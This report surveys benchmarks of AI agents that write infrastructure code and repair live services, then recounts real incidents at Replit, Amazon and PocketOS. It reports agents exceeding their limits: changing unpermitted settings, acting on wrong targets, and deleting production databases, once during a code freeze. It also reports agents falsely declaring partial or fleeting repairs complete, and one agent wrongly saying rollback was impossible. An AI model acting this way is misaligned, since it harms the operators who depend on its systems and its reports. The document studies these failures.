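An earlier study, *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (Zhang, Pan and colleagues, 2025), deployed models' code to a real AWS account, which SWE-InfraBench does not do. It tested six models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, on 153 tasks for CloudFormation, AWS's own infrastructure-as-code tool. About 25% of the models' templates deployed successfully on the first attempt. Syntax checks would have missed many of the failures, since 43% of syntactically correct templates failed to deploy.

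The researchers then showed each model its errors and let it try again. The average success rate rose to 52% within five attempts and 75% within 15. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's rate rose from 30% to 96%. Without the full history of attempts, models often reintroduced errors they had already fixed. Some problems needed human help, and when a cloud engineer who could see the reference answers added explicit hints, every model's success rate rose above 90% within 25 attempts.

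This kind of trial and error needs an environment where failures do no harm. Zhang and colleagues used an empty account and deleted everything after each attempt. They chose CloudFormation partly because it makes this cleanup easy, whereas a failed Terraform deployment can leave half-built resources behind. An agent that used trial and error in a company's live account could leave something to clean up after each failure.

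The agent also stops getting feedback once a template deploys, even if the template is wrong. In a sample of 51 tasks, only 25% of the final templates had all the resources and settings that an expert had listed as necessary. Of the templates to which security rules applied, 8.4% passed every rule. More than half of the templates that failed on security did so because of three AWS services, including security groups, the kind of resource that opened the orders database to the internet.

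### Valid but insecure

More recent models still write a lot of valid code that fails security checks. In *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026) tested seven models in May 2026 on 17 IaC-Eval tasks involving storage, encryption keys and networks. They wrote six versions of each task, with different amounts of security guidance, and ran each version five times, for 510 files per model. They then used two scanners, Trivy and Checkov, to check the valid files against security rules.

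The three large commercial models scored as follows. Claude Opus 4.5 appears in the paper as "Claude Opus 4", but the tests used version 4.5. The scanner results are for requests that stated the security rules in detail.

| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid settings, of all files | 85.3% | 80.4% | 78.6% |
| Valid plan, of all files | 62.4% | 71.2% | 59.4% |
| Passed Trivy, of valid files compared | 16.4% | 92.5% | 79.2% |
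| Passed Checkov, of valid files compared | 1.4% | 23.1% | 1.9% |

The models ranked differently on security than on validity. GPT-5.4 wrote the most files with valid settings but did worst on both security scanners, Trivy and Checkov. When requests included nothing about security, the three models did almost equally badly. In the same comparison, only 11 of their files passed Trivy and none passed Checkov.

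Checkov's figures overstate the danger. Its most common findings were that storage buckets didn't send event notifications and didn't keep a copy in another region. Neither omission lets an attacker in, and many companies would leave both features off to save money. Trivy is a better measure of danger here because the researchers counted only its findings of medium severity or above. With careful instructions, Claude Opus 4.5 passed Trivy most of the time. GPT-5.4, however, passed 51 times with general security advice but only 24 times with the detailed rules, which led it to attempt more complicated designs.

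Vargas and colleagues then gave each model the scanners' reports and one chance to revise its code. GPT-5.4's pass rate on Trivy rose from 17.7% to 61.4%, but its rate on Checkov reached only 2.8%. Claude Opus 4.5's rate on Checkov rose from 8.5% to 20.8%. The rates after revision exclude files that had already passed both scanners, so they don't cover the same files as the rates before. The revisions also seem to have broken some working code. GPT-5.4 had 435 valid files before revision and 355 afterwards, and the exclusion accounts for at most two of the lost files.

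Longer repair loops can undo earlier work too. Agyekum and Santos (2026), in *Does Fixing Break Security?*, analysed 5,968 runs in which one of two older models, Gemini 2.0 Flash or Mistral Large, had up to five chances to repair its Terraform code. The pass rate on security checks rose from 73% to 83%. But in 3.3% of runs by a strict count, and 13.8% by a loose one, a repair broke a check that had previously passed. If a model rewrites a file with two encrypted storage buckets and leaves one unencrypted, the strict count leaves this out because the encryption check still passes for the other bucket. Agyekum and Santos prefer the lower figure, but an unencrypted bucket is a real fault, so the true rate is probably higher than 3.3%.

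*TerraProbe* (Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas, 2026) reports a wider gap. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite removed the problem that Checkov had flagged in 83.3% of 96 repairs, but only 10.4% of the repaired files passed a full scan. The model was told to fix one problem and leave everything unrelated alone, so the second figure isn't a fair measure of it. Alsaid and colleagues also argue that many repairs stopped the scanner's warning without removing the underlying risk. Their main example is rule CKV2_AWS_11, which they describe as a ban on overly broad permissions. Vargas and colleagues list it as a check on network logging, so it is unclear what those repairs failed to fix.

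### What the tests leave out

None of these studies tested a model from autumn 2026. The newest models tested were GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5, and most of the others date from 2025 or earlier. Models have since become much better at coding in general. *From BERT to Frontier Agents* (2026) reports coding scores of 49% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024 and 97% for Claude Opus 5 in July 2026. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026) also reports that the top score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairs to ordinary software, had reached 97% by September. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 32% on SWE-InfraBench is therefore a poor guide to what a current agent would score.

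Single-attempt scores also understate what agents can do, because an agent can look up a setting, run a plan and correct its own mistakes. With documentation and retries, even GPT-4o reached 84.4% on Jouini's tasks, up from 41.4%. The same checks guided its retries and graded its work, which inflates the score. Still, a current agent can probably complete most small, self-contained tasks of this kind.

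Real infrastructure is rarely self-contained. The database rename described earlier, which destroys a database full of orders and creates an empty one, could pass tests like those in SWE-InfraBench because the template would contain a database with the right settings and the tests don't involve an existing database that could be lost. The tests also don't include live settings that have drifted from the files because of emergency fixes or, as *RIVA* (2026) notes, automatic scaling.

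Empty test accounts can also make models look worse. The most common error in Zhang and colleagues' study was a missing value for something such as a network or a login key, apparently because the models wrote code as if the user already had one, as would be true in most companies. Leaving existing systems out of tests matters because agents don't spend most of their time on new ones. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) found that agents identified as such on GitHub created new infrastructure in 34% of cases, more often than people did.

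The tests also leave out dependencies that nobody has written down. *Specification-Driven DevOps for Multi-Service Environments* (2026) points out that benchmarks usually supply a request written by an expert, so the model doesn't have to discover what the system needs. Suppose the agent in the opening example replaces the database's old access rule with a correct one for the web servers. If another team's nightly sales report relied on the old rule, the change would pass every check but stop the report from running.

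These benchmarks also don't measure how much the infrastructure would cost to run. A model could choose a database server ten times larger than necessary and still get a full score if the task didn't specify a size. Tarasova and colleagues acknowledge that code can pass their tests but be inefficient once deployed, and they suggest adding cost simulations.

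## How often agents' repairs of live systems succeed

Repairing a running service is harder to test than writing infrastructure files. Users keep sending requests while the agent works, and damage may remain after the agent has removed the fault that caused it. Some recoveries also don't last, so the result can depend on when the service is tested.

Published success rates for live repairs range from under 3% to almost 80%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what counts as a repair and how many faults each test runs at once.

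### Recovery under traffic, then a restart

*Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) tests recent models against a strict definition of success. Its 20 tasks use three applications running on Kubernetes: an online shop, a business management program, and a chat service modelled on Slack. The researchers introduce one or more faults, keep simulated users active, and give an agent an hour to restore the service. In one task, the database refuses new records and background jobs also fail. The agent can read metrics and logs, and has limited permission to change the system.

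A repair must pass an outcome gate and a safety gate. For the outcome gate, the researchers send fresh traffic for three minutes after the agent finishes and measure errors and delays. For the safety gate, they restart the affected service or repeat the event that triggered the fault, to see whether the repair lasts. They also check that protected data is intact and that the agent changed only what the task allowed. A scripted fix passes every task, and an agent that does nothing passes none.

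Of 3,000 runs, 1,139 passed both gates and 1,236 passed just one. A less thorough test could have counted many of those 1,236 as successes.

The best configuration, GPT-6 Astra at the second-highest of its five reasoning settings, scored 64.3% according to the paper's abstract, but the paper's results by task add up to 60.0%. The table below shows each model's score averaged over all reasoning settings. The last column is an estimate of how often a model would pass the same task three times in a row.

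| Model | Passed both gates | Three passes in a row |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 59.0% | 41.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.0% | 34.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 44.0% | 24.2% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 39.3% | 17.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.3% | 18.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 35.7% | 14.9% |
| GLM-5.3 | 30.7% | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 28.0% | 9.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 26.3% | 9.5% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 25.6% | 9.0% |

The last column matters to a company whose service keeps failing in the same way. Even GPT-6 Astra would often fix a fault once and fail to fix the same fault another time.

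Fu and colleagues chose tasks that target known weaknesses of leading models, so these scores don't estimate how agents would do on everyday incidents. Agents passed the easiest task in 115 of 150 runs and the hardest in two. With only 20 tasks, the 95% interval for GPT-6 Astra's pass rate runs from 43% to 74%, so its lead over Claude Opus 5.5 may be due to chance. Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, passing 18 percentage points more often.

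### Correct actions, failed repairs

Agents took their first correct action after a median of 3.3 minutes. In 55% of the runs with usable records, they eventually carried out every action in the reference solution. Of the runs in which they did so, only 59% passed, and the other 672 failed.

About half of these failures involved only the outcome gate, and in most of those, the service didn't return to normal during the three minutes of measurement. For example, a chat service with too few database connections might build up a queue of unsent messages. Raising the connection limit is the right fix, but the queue takes time to drain, and any duplicate messages remain until somebody removes them. If the agent stops as soon as it has corrected the setting, users are left with a service that still works badly.

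Nearly all the rest failed a safety check, often because the agent did something besides the correct actions. In 145 runs, it moved a maintenance job to another unsafe time. In 38, it fixed the connection limit but then raised it above the permitted maximum.

Agents that left a complete fix alone passed 70% of the time, compared with 53% for those that made further changes. Fu and colleagues conclude that agents mainly need to know when to stop. The comparison doesn't quite prove this, because further changes may be a result of a failing repair as well as a cause. An agent that can see the service is still unhealthy has good reason to keep changing things. The researchers also compared runs of the same task, and agents that finished within two minutes of their last correct action usually did better than those that waited five minutes or more. Differences in task difficulty can't explain that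 result, but some runs may still have gone worse than others from the start.

Agents also declared success after fixing only part of the problem. Twelve tasks had several faults each, and in 595 runs of those tasks the agent carried out only part of the solution. It declared the repair complete in 549 of those runs, but only 15 of the 595 passed. In the task with the refused records and failing jobs, an agent might restore the database permission, see a new record appear, and report success while the jobs still fail.

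An approval prompt offers little protection against this mistake, because the engineer can correctly approve every action the agent proposes without ever seeing the missing one. Someone has to check the whole service after the agent says it has finished, preferably against a list of everything that was broken.

An agent can also wrongly conclude from a single successful check that its repair worked. Fu and colleagues made a version of one task in which a hidden process broke the database again about once a second, so no repair could last. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had resolved the fault. Each time, it had tested a write during the brief moment when writes worked. On the normal version of the task, the same configuration repaired the fault and reported it correctly in all 17 runs. Waiting longer and repeating the test would have exposed the problem.

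In 782 failed runs, the agent's change was in place when the agent finished but didn't last through a restart or the next occurrence of the trigger. This can happen when an agent changes a setting in a running program but not in the file the program reads when it starts.

In 448 failed runs, which overlap with those 782, the agent made a settings change that the task didn't permit. In 261 of the 439 runs with records, the setting belonged to a different part of the system from the fault. In another 57, the agent changed the right setting but exceeded its limit. The researchers hid their checks from the agents, so some of these changes may have broken rules that a human engineer wouldn't have known about either. Separately, vague instructions also lead agents to act on the wrong objects.

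More reasoning didn't help much. Among the eight models with five reasoning settings, the pass rate rose from 39.2% at the lowest setting to 43.8% at the highest, and the uncertainty range for that difference includes zero. The average cost of a run rose from $1.46 to $3.38. Some facts, such as whether a queue has drained, can be learned only by checking the live system, however long an agent reasons before acting.

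In 325 runs, the agent ran out of time or permitted steps without declaring that it had finished, and only eight of those runs had repaired the system. These runs account for about a third of GPT-6 Astra's failures. Such failures are easier to handle than false reports of success, because an engineer can see that the incident is still open and take over. An engineer who is wrongly told that the repair succeeded may stop working on the incident.

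### One incident or sixty faults

Older models have scored higher on a test with a less demanding definition of repair. *SREGym* (Clark, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested agents running Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.5 on 90 problems in live Kubernetes systems, one incident at a time. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the best result, mitigating 78.5% of incidents when run in Stratus, an agent built for operations work that can undo a failed attempt and try again. Kimi K2.5 mitigated 40.4% in the same agent.

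The researchers repeated the test with brief, unrelated disturbances in the background, such as a container that crashes and recovers by itself. The success rate of Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 78.5% to 61.1%. Claude Code, a coding agent using the same model, stayed at about 76%. All the agents diagnosed fewer incidents correctly because they tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly they found, even when it was unrelated to the outage.

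Most of the 90 problems came from older benchmarks or resembled problems in them. Agents did much worse on the 13 of these with new kinds of failure. Even without the disturbances, the three strongest combinations of agent and model both diagnosed and repaired the fault in only 15% to 28% of runs on those 13, compared with 58% to 64% on the problems from older benchmarks.

One of the new problems is a retry storm. A service waits only 50 milliseconds for a reply before trying again, up to 30 times. This does no harm when the system is quiet. Under heavy load, a short slowdown makes every reply late, so the service sends many repeat requests, which keep the system overloaded after the original slowdown has passed. To understand the failure, an agent has to connect the retry setting with the shortage of computing capacity. No agent identified both causes in problems of this kind.

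Clark and colleagues check that the fault is gone and the system is healthy, but they don't describe restarting the system or waiting to see whether the repair lasts. Some repairs that count in SREGym might therefore fail in Incident-Arena. Clark and colleagues also report that the checks in ITBench, an older benchmark, are weak enough that a script that only keeps restarting containers could pass 8 of the 18 repair problems without fixing the underlying defect.

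Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, made the task harder by letting incidents overlap. They introduced about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at a time and 11 at the peak. The agent ran every two minutes, for at most 110 seconds, and had to work out from a stream of alerts how many faults were active. It had four to twelve minutes to repair each fault before the test program removed it.

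The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. It grouped the alerts by fixed rules and called a language model once per round to diagnose faults and plan repairs. A script with no language model came second, with 33.5.

The score gives equal credit for three stages. The agent must link a fault's alerts to an incident (*a*), name the responsible service and the faulty item within it (*b*), and repair it (*c*). Each letter is 1 if the agent succeeds and 0 if it fails. A later stage earns credit only if the agent has also passed the earlier ones. For *N* faults, the score is

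100 × (1 − *d*/2) × (1/*N*) × Σ (*a* + *ab* + *abc*)/3.

The letter *d* is 1 if the agent attempts a forbidden operation, such as reading a protected secret, and 0 otherwise, so one attempt halves the score. Tian and colleagues give an example with four faults:

| Fault | Alerts linked | Cause located | Repaired | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| 2 | Yes | No, right service but wrong item | No, failed again after a restart | 1/3 |
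| 3 | No | No | No | 0 |
| 4 | No | No | No | 0 |

The credits add up to 4/3. Dividing by four faults and multiplying by 100 gives a score of 33.3, or 16.7 if the agent attempted something forbidden. A second agent that linked and located all four faults without repairing any would earn two-thirds of the credit for each. It would score 66.7, twice the first agent's 33.3.

In the actual results, the method that scored 41.3 repaired only 1.7% of the faults while they were active, and no method averaged more than 2.4%. The scores therefore mostly measure how well agents sorted alerts and found causes.

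The schedule matters as well. Tian and colleagues also ran a simple agent, using Kimi K2.5, in shorter tests with fewer faults that stayed open until the end:

| | 5 faults, left open | 10 faults, left open | About 60 faults, removed after 4–12 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults repaired | 50.0% | 18.3% | 0.6% |
| Score out of 100 | 38.9 | 34.8 | 25.4 |

The agent's repair rate fell from one in two to about one in 170, while its score fell by only a third. The researchers caution that the extra faults don't explain the whole drop, because the tests differed in several other ways, including how often the agent ran. The lower rate alone understates what the agent can repair when it has fewer faults to deal with and more time.

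A test's time limit can make a slow repair count as a failure. In one run, an agent needed to roll back a release with a wrong version label. It found the right service, but first made two configuration changes that had no effect and proposed a patch that the test's safety rules rejected. When it then tried the rollback, the test program removed the fault before the repair could take effect. In production, the fault would have remained and the rollback might well have worked, though after a longer outage and two unnecessary changes.

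Tian and colleagues also compared each method with having no agent. With Kimi K2.5, four of the nine methods that used a language model left users with 24% to 50% more failed or slow requests than with no agent. With GPT-5.6 Luna, the same four methods reduced the number by 6% to 23%. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the comparison uses only one run without an agent for each application. The researchers chose these two inexpensive models to limit costs, and the results are weak evidence of how GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would perform.

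### Finding the fault and choosing the remedy

If agents diagnose faults well but choose remedies badly, that supports keeping them read-only. Qi, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Really Recover Microservice Failures?*, tested the two abilities separately with R2Act, a benchmark of 302 recorded incidents from a demonstration shop, with eight kinds of fault in six services. Models received the logs, metrics and other evidence, and had to diagnose each incident and write a recovery plan. They couldn't investigate further or try a second plan.

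The researchers tested models from the Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax, DeepSeek and GLM families. The strongest versions, which could draw on retrieved material, named the faulty service in 91.4% to 99.7% of incidents. But only 36.8% to 60.3% of their recovery plans were valid, meaning they had a suitable action, the right target and any other necessary details. Even when a model correctly identified both the service and the type of fault, 39.5% to 62.0% of its plans were invalid.

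The five models named the right service in 88% to 100% of incidents involving DNS, the system that turns service names into network addresses, but none of them produced a valid repair plan for any of these incidents. In one incident, the shop's cart service can't look up the address of another service it needs. A model may correctly name the cart service and the DNS fault, then propose restarting the cart service, which doesn't fix the lookup. A valid plan has to repair the lookup and specify which dependency the fault affects.

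DNS faults make up 96 of the 302 incidents, and without them the best model's share of valid plans would rise from 60% to 88%. Some of the failed plans may have been close to correct. Qi and colleagues note that DNS plans often left out the required dependency. An agent on a live system could look up that detail or be asked for it.

The researchers also ran one model's plans on a live cluster. All 146 plans they had already judged valid worked. They didn't count successes among the other 156, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the plans judged invalid would have failed.

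A lookup table that assigned one remedy to each type of fault, such as adding copies of a service when its processors were overloaded, did almost as well as the best model. Given the correct diagnosis, the table produced valid plans for 59.9% of incidents, compared with 60.3% for the best model, whose own diagnoses were almost always right. A company may not need a language model to choose the action for familiar faults with a standard remedy.

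In SREGym, by contrast, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 repaired more incidents (78.5%) than it correctly diagnosed (61.5%). Across agents and conditions, repairs succeeded 68% to 89% of the time after a correct diagnosis and 22% to 62% after a wrong one. Sometimes an agent recognised a symptom and applied a remedy that worked without understanding the cause. In other cases, it saw that the fault was still there and tried something else.

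The chance to try again probably explains much of the difference between the two tests. But each attempt can change a live system. In quiet conditions, Stratus with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. If each attempt needed approval, an engineer would have to review all of them, including those based on a wrong diagnosis.

Diagnosis can be harder than Qi and colleagues' results suggest. In May 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that the best model in its test of Kubernetes incidents, Claude Opus 4.7, scored only 47%. Models lost marks for blaming extra components along with the right one. In one incident, a network rule blocked all traffic to a shop's front page, and the model had to name that rule. The test by Qi and colleagues covers only six services and eight kinds of fault, so a model has far fewer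 wrong answers to choose from.

A correct diagnosis can also rest on poor evidence. Fu and colleagues cite Cloud-OpsBench, a benchmark of 754 diagnosis tasks, which reports 76% accuracy in finding the root cause but only 38% on a measure of whether the evidence supports the answer. An engineer who has to act on a correct diagnosis with poor evidence may reject it after checking, or learn to accept the agent's answers without checking.

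### What remains after the service returns

A service can be back online before the repair is finished. In *InfraBench*, Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 tasks, including restoring power to a server and recovering a damaged database. They separated checks of whether the system worked from checks of whether the repair lasted and whether the agent had cleaned up.

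| What the researchers checked | Checks passed |
|---|---|
| The system works | 91.5% |
| The repair lasts | 80.9% |
| Nothing is left to clean up | 38.9% |

The cleanup figure comes from only two tasks. One recreates an incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server's new identity did not match the central registry. Agents often restored the connection, but in 53 of 54 attempts they left a marker showing that the incident was still open. Leaving the marker is a much less serious fault than making a repair that disappears when the server restarts.

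The best combination, Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code, passed every check in 77.8% of attempts. Its average score was higher, at 89.2%, because an attempt earned partial credit for the checks it passed. The 77.8% figure matters more to a company deciding whether to leave an agent unattended. The test also included Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, but no OpenAI models.

Gao and colleagues also found that agents could do damage while still investigating. In one task, a database's recent changes are stored in a separate log. Opening the database can trigger a routine process that discards information needed to recover those changes, so an engineer should copy the log first. In 13 of the 18 combinations, the agent made this mistake or a similar one in at least one attempt. An agent told only to investigate can still destroy evidence unless it works on a copy or its permissions prevent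 any write.

### Compared with human experts

None of the success rates above comes with a human score on the same tasks. A 60% pass rate might be poor for an engineer who knows the system well but good for someone with an hour to repair an unfamiliar one.

Fu and colleagues cite one direct comparison between human administrators and automated methods. In DBA-Bench, a July 2026 test with 106 problems on live PostgreSQL databases, the administrators safely repaired 93.4% of scenarios, compared with 17.9% for the best automated method. The administrators' score suggests that the tasks were solvable and that the standard for a safe repair could be met. But Fu and colleagues don't say in their summary which models the automated methods used or how much time the administrators had. Current agents may therefore score differently, especially since Claude Opus 5.5 did much better than Claude Opus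 5 on the same set of repairs.

*DiagDBench* (2026), a newer database test, also reports "persistent performance limitations" across several agents that diagnose and repair databases. Its 454 test cases, annotated by experts, draw on manuals and records of real incidents at companies. The real incidents may make it a better guide to everyday database work than tests built entirely from invented faults.

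None of the tests described here included Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4. The closest evidence is Incident-Arena's results for GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1. The newer models may well do better.

The repair tests also leave out false alarms. According to Fu and colleagues' survey of benchmarks, only one fully tests cases in which nothing is wrong, and it doesn't let agents change anything. An agent that scores well on the repair tests might still restart or reconfigure a healthy service because of a misleading alert, and its score wouldn't show how often that happens.

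## Wrong targets, excess scope and the incidents on record

An agent that deletes the wrong database creates a new problem, often in a system that was working, whereas one that fails to fix a broken service leaves engineers with a problem they already had. The delete command may run without error, in which case nothing alerts the engineers until customers complain.

A person who has to approve the deletion could stop it if the approval prompt shows the mistake. In several of the best-known incidents, the prompt might not have shown it.

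### From a clear instruction to a vague one

UnderSpecBench, Ji and colleagues' benchmark, measures how often agents act on the wrong object or do more than the user wanted. Its 69 kinds of task include deleting old code branches, restarting programs and silencing alerts. Many draw on real accidents, such as the deletion of a production database at the software company GitLab in 2017.

The researchers produced 32 versions of each task's instruction, or 2,208 in all, and kept the system, the tools and the correct action the same. The versions differed in how clearly they stated the action (four levels), how precisely they identified the object (four levels), and whether they placed the work on a contained system or on a shared or production one.

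One task is to roll back a release in staging, a copy of the live system which engineers use for final tests. The versions below are invented, but they vary in the same ways. Suppose a shop runs a program called `checkout` in both staging and production.

| What differs | Instruction |
|---|---|
| Nothing, fully clear | "Roll back `checkout` in staging to revision 41." |
| Target less certain | "Roll back `checkout` to revision 41." |
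| Target very uncertain | "Roll back the bad release." |
| Intent unclear | "`checkout` in staging has been odd since Tuesday. Can you deal with it?" |
| Stakes higher | "Roll back `checkout` in staging to revision 41. Live orders run on this cluster too." |

An agent that gets "Roll back `checkout` to revision 41" has two candidates. It can ask which one the user means, or it can guess. If it guesses production and uses Helm, a common tool for managing applications on Kubernetes, the command might be:

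```
helm rollback checkout 41 --namespace production
```

An approver who expected the target to be staging can catch the mistake by noticing the last word, but an on-call colleague who never saw the original request has no reason to refuse.

The agent can also choose the right program and still do too much. Rolling back everything in staging would fix `checkout` but would undo other teams' work.

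Ji and colleagues ran each instruction in an isolated container, with imitations of heavier tools such as Kubernetes. After each run, a program compared the system with its earlier state to identify which objects the agent had changed. The researchers had switched approval prompts off, so they measured what agents do when nobody checks. They did not measure how many of the wrong actions a person would have stopped.

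### How often agents crossed a boundary

Agents crossed at least one boundary in 55.8% to 67.8% of the runs in which they acted, by changing the wrong object, exceeding the necessary scope, or both. As a share of all runs, the range is 27.0% to 46.3%. The paper's abstract gives the higher range as a share of "runs", without saying that it covers only those in which the agent acted.

| Agent and model | Acted | Crossed a boundary, share of all runs | Crossed a boundary, share of runs with an action | Asked the user a question |
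|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.4% | 27.0% | 55.8% | 44.5% |
| OpenCode, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 47.7% | 27.9% | 58.5% | 38.3% |
| OpenCode, Codex-5.1-mini | 57.5% | 32.2% | 56.0% | 10.5% |
| Codex, Codex-5.1-mini | 48.1% | 32.6% | 67.8% | 31.8% |
| OpenCode, DeepSeek-v4 | 83.0% | 46.3% | 55.8% | 1.7% |

The share of all runs better indicates how much damage an unsupervised agent would do per instruction. The share of runs with an action is closer to what an approver would face, because an agent that stops to ask a question hasn't proposed anything to approve. DeepSeek-v4 did the most damage overall because it rarely stopped to ask questions, although its individual actions were no worse than those of Claude Haiku 4.5.

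The differences in results between clear and vague instructions are more informative than the averages. Neither range predicts how often an agent would go wrong at a company, because only two of the 32 versions of each instruction fully state both the action and the object, so the averages mostly reflect instructions that the researchers deliberately made vague. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Codex-5.1-mini are also small models, well behind the leading ones of late 2026.

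### Certainty about the target

The next table compares results for the clearest and vaguest instructions, and for lower and higher stakes, across all five configurations. The last three columns cover only runs in which the agent acted.

| What varied | Agent acted | Did the right thing and nothing more | Changed a wrong object | Exceeded the scope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target, certain to vague | 70.9% → 59.5% | 67.9% → 8.6% | 9.6% → 75.1% | 31.4% → 87.0% |
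| Intent, clear to vague | 72.3% → 58.5% | 50.9% → 29.4% | 31.9% → 50.4% | 47.3% → 66.3% |
| Stakes, low to high | 65.5% → 64.0% | 42.4% → 43.0% | 37.3% → 37.6% | 54.9% → 54.3% |

Requests with a vague target caused by far the most harm. Agents usually picked a plausible object from the files or services nearby and acted on it. When the target was unique, they could often work out what a loosely worded request meant. Even then, nearly a third of their actions went further than necessary, so agents still need limits on scope when a request names the object precisely.

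Signs of high stakes made almost no difference. This is partly reasonable, since an engineer who is clearly ordered to restart a production server should do so. The pooled figures mix clear orders with vague ones, and caution matters mainly for the vague ones. Ji and colleagues also note that they tested only two levels of stakes, so the contrast was weaker than for target and intent.

Agents asked more questions as the target became less certain, but not consistently more as the intent became vaguer or the stakes rose. The researchers think this is because an agent with three candidate servers has an obvious question to ask, whereas an agent about to do something dangerous may not be missing any particular fact. If so, a company can't count on an agent to pause before an action just because it is destructive. The program running the model also affected how often it asked. Codex-5.1-mini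 asked a question in 31.8% of runs in Codex, OpenAI's own coding agent, but in only 10.5% in OpenCode. Ji and colleagues suspect that Codex makes asking easier, but they didn't test this.

The type of task also made a large difference. Agents exceeded the scope 59.8% of the time on deployment and traffic tasks and 77.2% of the time on infrastructure, capacity and monitoring tasks, compared with 14.4% to 37.6% in the seven other areas. Changing a shared traffic rule or a limit on log storage affects everything that depends on it, whereas deleting one old file affects only that file. The infrastructure figure is shaky because the paper lists seven such tasks in one place and three in another. Ji and colleagues recommend keeping a person in the loop for work on such shared systems and allowing full autonomy only where a mistake stays contained.

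### Replit: one database for testing and live data

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, a service whose agent writes software from users' descriptions. Fortune (2025), citing Lemkin's posts, reported that the agent deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but Replit had no setting that enforced the freeze. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes Lemkin's complaint that the agent broke the freeze again seconds after a post about the problem. According to SaaStr, the agent had direct access to production data while it worked on development, and the company hadn't realised that the preview and development versions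 used the same database.

Nobody approved the deletion. An approval prompt might have stopped it, since Lemkin had asked the agent not to change anything. On an ordinary working day, he could easily have approved a command to clear what looked like test data, because it would have seemed harmless to anyone who believed the two databases were separate.

After the deletion, the agent told Lemkin that rollback was impossible, but he tried it and it worked. That error is one reason to be wary of the agent's much-quoted explanation that it had panicked. Another is that a model generates such explanations afterwards, in answer to a question.

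Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion "should never be possible". The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can only plan. According to Replit's documentation in 2026, the agent reads production data through a read-only copy.

### Amazon's Cost Explorer: two accounts of one outage

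In December 2025, an interruption hit Cost Explorer, the AWS service that customers use to track their spending. The *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, caused it by choosing to delete and recreate an environment, a far more destructive fix than the job needed.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error" (a misconfigured role), not AI. A role is a set of permissions that a person or program can take on. Amazon wrote that the interruption affected one service in one of 39 regions and that no customers contacted it about the interruption. The company also argued that the same thing could happen with any developer tool or manual action, and it denied the newspaper's claim that a second event had affected AWS.

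The two accounts of the December outage can both be true. Kiro may have chosen to delete the environment, and the misconfigured role may have given it permission to do so. Amazon's statement explains why the action was possible, but not who or what selected it or how engineers restored the service.

Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have done the same damage. But an engineer with permission to delete the whole environment will usually look for a less drastic way to fix a small fault, and Ji and colleagues' results suggest that agents do this less reliably.

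Amazon also added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for production access, which implies that such access hadn't always needed a second person's agreement. But a colleague who agrees that an engineer needs access to Cost Explorer has not reviewed the commands that an agent will later run with that access.

### The sign-off rule at Amazon's retail arm

Amazon's shopping website had several serious outages in one week in March 2026, including one in which customers couldn't check out or access their accounts for six hours. An internal briefing obtained by the *Financial Times* described a "trend of incidents" with a "high blast radius" and linked them to changes made with generative AI, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. Dave Treadwell, a senior vice president, told staff in an email that the site's availability had "not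 been good recently".

Amazon already had ordinary code review. Under the new rule, junior and mid-level engineers also needed a senior engineer's sign-off for every code change they made with AI.

According to Wharton's *Governing AI Agents*, Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved AI tools directly. The company said this incident happened because an engineer acted on wrong advice, which an agent had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and not because of faulty AI-written code.

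This is the clearest case here of a person failing to stop an agent's mistake. The engineer was free to reject the agent's advice but followed it. Giving the agent read-only access wouldn't have helped, because the engineer made the change.

The sign-off rule might not have prevented that outage. A senior engineer would have had to know that the wiki page was out of date or check the advice against the live system. If the engineer who read the agent's answer then changed a setting by hand, the change might not have counted as AI-assisted code. The rule may work better for faulty code, because the reviewer can see the lines in question. These accounts describe the rule's introduction, so they contain no figures on whether outages became rarer afterwards or how many changes senior engineers rejected.

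### PocketOS: a token in an unrelated file

PocketOS makes software that some car rental firms use for bookings, payments and vehicle records. On April 24, 2026, an agent deleted its production database in about nine seconds. PocketOS's founder, Crane, gives an unusually detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, and the cloud provider, Railway, has published its own.

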